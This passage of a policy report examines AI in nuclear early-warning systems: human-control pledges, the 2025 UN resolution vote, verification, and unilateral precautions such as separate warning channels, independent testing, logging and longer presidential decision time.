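The history of biological weapons supports both sides. The United States renounced them on its own in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then violated it with a huge secret programme. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the convention has lacked a working verification system for decades. So the sceptics are right that a major power may cheat on a promise nobody can check. But the United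 States did not resume making biological weapons, probably because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germs, so its restraint lasted without depending on Soviet honesty.

A promise that requires states to give up nothing they want is easy to keep but may change nothing. Ford makes this criticism of the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the same view. A moratorium on warning software would require more of states, since commanders want AI there. It would therefore do more good if states kept it, but they would also be more tempted to break it.

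How much verification is enough depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the aim of verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit (quoted in Mittelsteadt). Secretly building 500 missiles could give a state a dangerous advantage, while secretly putting a neural network in its warning system would give it somewhat better warning at most, and might cause more false alarms. By Nitze's standard, a moratorium on warning software needs less certain verification than a limit on missiles, except where better warning would substantially strengthen a vulnerable force.

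A state's own auditors are best placed to check such a promise in the near future. They can hold the necessary security clearances, read the source code and return after each update without giving secrets to a rival. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust their reports, especially from a country without an independent legislature or courts. But a state that keeps a moratorium mainly to prevent its own mistakes needs those audits anyway, because a contractor could put a neural network into an update without senior commanders knowing.

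## What have states agreed so far, and what could they do in the meantime?

Governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None has publicly promised to keep neural networks, or any other type of model, out of early warning or decision support. A moratorium is therefore a long way off, but governments could take smaller precautions now, most without waiting for a rival to act.

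### Which actions do the promises cover?

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise so far in a joint paper presented at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

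The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge broader than the Biden–Xi statement. Suppose a neural network classifies a hot spot over Siberia as a missile launch, and no officer looks at the satellite data. This fits the Biden–Xi statement because the president still decides what to do. But judging the hot spot informs that decision and is surely critical to it, so under the 2022 pledge a person has to be involved at that point too.

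In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The principle covers what happens after the president has decided, such as whether a crew or a computer launches the missile. The section is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system.

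| Commitment | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Implied | Covered if "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, US law | Not covered | Implied | Covered |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Covered | Implied | Covered |
| Russian report to the same conference | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |

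Even the 2022 pledge depends on how governments interpret "critical". In the 1970s, US satellites were already separating rocket plumes from background heat automatically, without an officer approving each step. If such filtering is critical, the three governments were already breaking the pledge when they made it. If it is not, the pledge would also allow them to use a neural network that deletes suspected false tracks before anyone sees them, although it might delete a real missile.

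The pledge also requires a person to be involved, but that person need not understand how the system reached its conclusion. An officer who reads "launch, 97 per cent" and presses a button to confirm it would meet this requirement. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop offers little help because officials wrote it for weapons. It requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and a launch detector has no targets to authorise.

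More recent statements are no more precise. In its report to the 2026 review conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. It left out the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The change could make the promise stricter, since officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical, or looser, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough. Russia reported that human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", and France referred back to the 2022 pledge. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

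The US State Department repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, but as Kimball notes, the published version leaves it out. The pledge reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in South Korea. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint along with the three states that made the 2022 pledge, so at least four nuclear-armed states have accepted the word "informing". They have not worked out together what it requires. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* reported in September 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were holding no talks on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

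### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico had proposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that rule out systems able to "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry them out.

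The resolution is not legally binding, and its request to publish policies may cover only five countries. The request is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say it does not apply to them. The resolution lists hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times among the dangers, but does not address whether people can follow a model's reasoning. A government could comply with every paragraph and still use black-box models throughout its warning centre, as long as officers supervised them.

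The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

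In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. The three governments repeated their 2022 pledge and objected that the resolution does not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This seems a weak reason to vote against a demand that they say they already meet, even though the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, and not, for example, for reducing false alarms. They may have been more concerned about having to publish and explain their policies, though they did not say so.

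The United States gave a broader reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), its delegation feared "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Britain and France did not vote against the companion text, which passed by 167 votes to 5, so their objection seems to concern nuclear weapons specifically. The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

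### Russia's objection to undefined terms

A year before the vote, Russia had objected to much of the vocabulary a moratorium would need. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, summarised by the Arms Control Association, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

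This argument suits a state that wants no new limits, but it is also fair, because SIPRI found that states disagree even about the older phrase "human in the loop".

Negotiators could get around the problem by agreeing on a test instead of a legal definition of explainability. For a launch classifier, they could use the test described earlier, in which engineers alter a recording and check that the score changes by as much as the model's stated reasons imply. Russia might still refuse for other reasons.

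### A failed conference and two appeals

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Kimball writes that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of every passage that committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even hold urgent discussions. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". These states are therefore unlikely to accept limits on their warning software in the same forum.

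Two months later, more than 200 people gathered near Rome for the assembly of Nobel laureates described earlier. According to Clarke, they included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their best-known demand, in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The treaty would achieve little unless it defined "reckless", because no government thinks that its own integration of AI is reckless.

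The assembly's other requests would be easier to act on. It asks governments to extend decision time, move away from launch on warning and carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state searches its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to a launch. Five organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington and the Grandview Institution in Beijing, had backed these reviews that February. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), they name AI in attack warning systems as one of the dangers.

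The newest appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026) reports that they called on nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control and warned that AI in command and early warning systems could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensating test victims, though compensation for past tests is a much easier concession than a change to a warning system.

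### Precautions that need no treaty

States could take many narrower measures that fall between a general pledge and a ban. The Firebreaks project, run by the Arms Control Association, the European Leadership Network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, aims to produce a list of them. Its researchers plan to try the options in tabletop exercises about US forces, then ask specialists whether the options would suit other countries. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes this method but makes no recommendations.

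The project's researchers may propose measures like those in Kimball's July speech, which drew on their work. Kimball wants automatic "tripwires" in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. He also suggests a standing group of government experts, to whom nuclear-armed states would report on their AI tools.

The table compares eight measures. Most assume that a state is already using learned models, or soon will be.

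| Measure | Risk it mainly reduces | Who could adopt it alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning channel free of learned models | One model's error appearing on every screen | Any state with older software | Maintaining two systems |
| No alarm from a model alone | False alarms | Any state | Later or missed detections |
| Independent testing | Faulty models entering service | Any state | Delay, and testers with security clearances |
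| Logs and rollback | Repeated errors | Any state | Keeping staff trained on the old version |
| Purchasing standards | Opaque tools arriving by contract | Any defence ministry | Fewer bidders |
| Incident notices and hotlines | A rival misreading an alert | One state can offer, but two must take part | Revealing weaknesses |
| Joint failure studies | Errors that neither side has noticed | Nobody | Little money, but years of work |
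| Ending reliance on launch on warning | Any false alarm, whatever its cause | States with forces that can survive an attack | Possible loss of silo-based missiles |

### A second opinion without a neural network

A state that installs a neural network could keep its rule-based warning software running on separate computers with a separate screen. Officers could then compare the network's output with the older software's, just as US commands could compare computer warnings with direct sensor data after June 1980.

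The two channels have to receive raw data separately from the sensor. If a neural network cleans up the satellite data before it reaches both programs, a missile that the network removes as noise will be missing from both screens. Keeping the channels separate is cheap while the older software still works with the satellites in orbit, but it becomes expensive when contractors design a new satellite around learned processing. Governments should therefore ask for raw data before they order the satellite. Officers also need regular shifts with the network switched off, or they will forget how to judge a signal without it.

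A related rule would prevent a model from raising an attack alarm by itself. In an invented example, the older software misses 5 per cent of attacks and raises 100 false alarms per million harmless events. The neural network misses 1 per cent and raises 20 false alarms, 10 of which the older software also raises. If the two miss attacks independently, the results are:

| What can raise the alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms |
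|---|---|---|
| Older software only | 5% | 100 |
| Neural network only | 1% | 20 |
| Either one | 0.05% | 110 |
| Only both together | 6% | 10 |

The rule allows a country to use the older software alone or together with the network. Requiring both to agree would remove 90 per cent of the older software's false alarms but miss about one more attack in 100. This looks worthwhile for a country with submarines that would survive an attack. But the network could then block any alarm from the older software, and an adversary would try to build missiles that the network failed to recognise. A safer version would send every alarm from the older software to the duty officers as "unconfirmed" and call senior commanders automatically only when both programs agreed.

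Either version gives up some of the network's advantage, since the network alone would have missed only 1 per cent of attacks. A state whose missiles are all in silos might refuse to accept that.

### Testing by people who can refuse

The Federation of American Scientists argues that nuclear uses of AI need their own tests, because general certificates for AI software will not apply to them. It wants testers to measure false alarms, vulnerability to deliberate manipulation, and "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. It also wants them to test the officers and the model as a team.

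The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives the most detailed plan for organising such tests. Five US bodies would write the framework, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains US warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply it. Testers would check how often a model invented facts when working on realistic military data. They would also stage attacks on the model and watch how operators used it when tired, distracted or under pressure. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve the main trade-offs in nuclear modernisation.

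Tests with tired operators would fill a gap, because the published experiments on automation bias used cadets and civilians with no warning duties. One weakness of the plan is that it names false statements by generative models as a leading technical danger, but not the failure of a classifier on unfamiliar data, which matters more in early warning. Another is that STRATCOM would help to write the rules, apply them and use the approved tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls for independent review of high-risk systems, and review is independent only if someone outside the command that wants a tool can refuse to approve it.

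Team tests would be affordable. The earlier calculation of accidental-launch risk assumed that officers wrongly accept only one false attack report in 100. Testers could check this by giving 30 officers 10 convincing false alarms each, hidden among routine exercises. If the officers accepted none of the 300 false alarms, that would roughly support the assumption, although ten results from one officer provide less evidence than one result from each of ten officers. About three acceptances would also be consistent with the assumption, but ten or more would show that it was probably wrong.

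Approval also has to lapse when a tool's use changes. The Federation wants "firebreaks" that require new tests and authorisation before a support tool moves into a more sensitive role. Without such a rule, a nuclear warning centre could adopt the Pentagon's planned engine for combining missile data, even if its testers had considered only missile defence.

### Logs, contracts and laws

When a model makes a mistake, engineers need to know what data it received, which version was running and what the officers saw. Storing all this is cheap. The Pentagon's planned engine would take in up to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use:

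30 MB × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 16 million MB, or 16 terabytes a year

That would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, though bursts of data would add to the total. With a full log, the engineers who failed to reproduce NORAD's error of November 1979 could have run the same data through the system again, though the log alone would not have explained the error.

Rollback means returning to the last approved version after a failure. It takes minutes if the old version is still installed and the staff still know how to use it. A log and a rollback would reduce the chance of a second false alarm, like the one on 6 June 1980, but neither would prevent the first.

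Governments have the most influence over a contractor before they sign the contract. They could require developers to deliver each sensor's results separately, document the training data and get approval before retraining a model in service. They could also make validation on realistic test cases a condition in requests like the Pentagon's, rather than just an advantage for bidders. This would be one of the cheapest improvements, though it might deter some small companies, which find secret test data hard to obtain.

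Congress could also go further than section 1638 by refusing to fund any learned model for assessing nuclear attacks until an independent tester had certified it. Unlike a statement of policy, a funding condition would stop a project that ignored it.

AI companies could act too. Participants at the Federation's February 2026 roundtable thought the leading companies should set "redlines" against using their models for nuclear launch authority. These would affect the use of language models, because few organisations can build the best ones, but would do little about launch classifiers, which a defence contractor could train without those companies' help.

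### Telling a rival about a mistake

Some false alarms are dangerous because the other side can see the response. A Soviet officer who noticed American bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980 would not have known that a faulty chip was responsible.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. States could extend this promise to false alarms caused by software, and China and the United States could make a similar one. A notice would only have to state that a false alarm had occurred and that any movement of forces was a precaution, without describing the model.

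Governments dislike admitting that their warning systems fail, and a reassuring message may not be believed, because a state planning an attack would send one too. A message is more convincing if the other side can check it. If Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch had reached Russian radar crews, they could have checked it against the flight they saw. Better delivery of such notices might therefore help as much as a new agreement. The Federation mentions CATALINK, a proposed emergency link between leaders, as something to build on.

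Engineers from rival states could also study failures together. They could run openly available image models, rather than their own software, on simulated launches and sunlit clouds, then compare the mistakes without revealing anything about either side's satellites. This would not make anyone safer next year, but it could produce agreed tests that would answer Russia's complaint about undefined terms, and the engineers would know whom to call after a real incident.

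### Waiting for the first explosion

The most effective measure would be to give the president more time to decide. In Blair's timetable the president has from minute 10 to minute 17, but a president who was willing to lose the silo-based missiles could wait until minute 30. That would give 20 minutes to think instead of 7, and by then almost any false alarm would be apparent, because no warheads would have exploded. Waiting would protect against a neural network's error just as well as against a faulty chip, a stray test signal or a research rocket.

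A slower response also leaves time for diplomacy. One panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis, because talks between people are slower and more restrained than automated decisions. A state can combine faster warning software with a slower launch plan, but the minutes gained are safe only if no plan requires officers to use them to fire sooner.

The president could adopt this policy alone, even secretly, without foreign verification, and it would immediately reduce the danger from American false alarms. It would not protect the United States from a Russian or Chinese false alarm, which is a reason to discuss the policy with both governments, as Kimball recommends.

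The policy has drawbacks. In a real attack, the United States could lose most of its silo-based missiles and would have to retaliate mainly from submarines. The president might die while waiting, so someone else would need clear authority to order retaliation, and giving more people that authority could lead to unauthorised use. Commanders would also have to rehearse waiting, since they now practise steps that lead towards a launch within half an hour.

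The United States, Britain and France can accept these drawbacks because they have enough missiles at sea. A state that depends on silos would first have to build forces that could survive an attack, which would take many years and a lot of money. Until then, its leaders would probably choose the less demanding precautions and stay ready to launch quickly.
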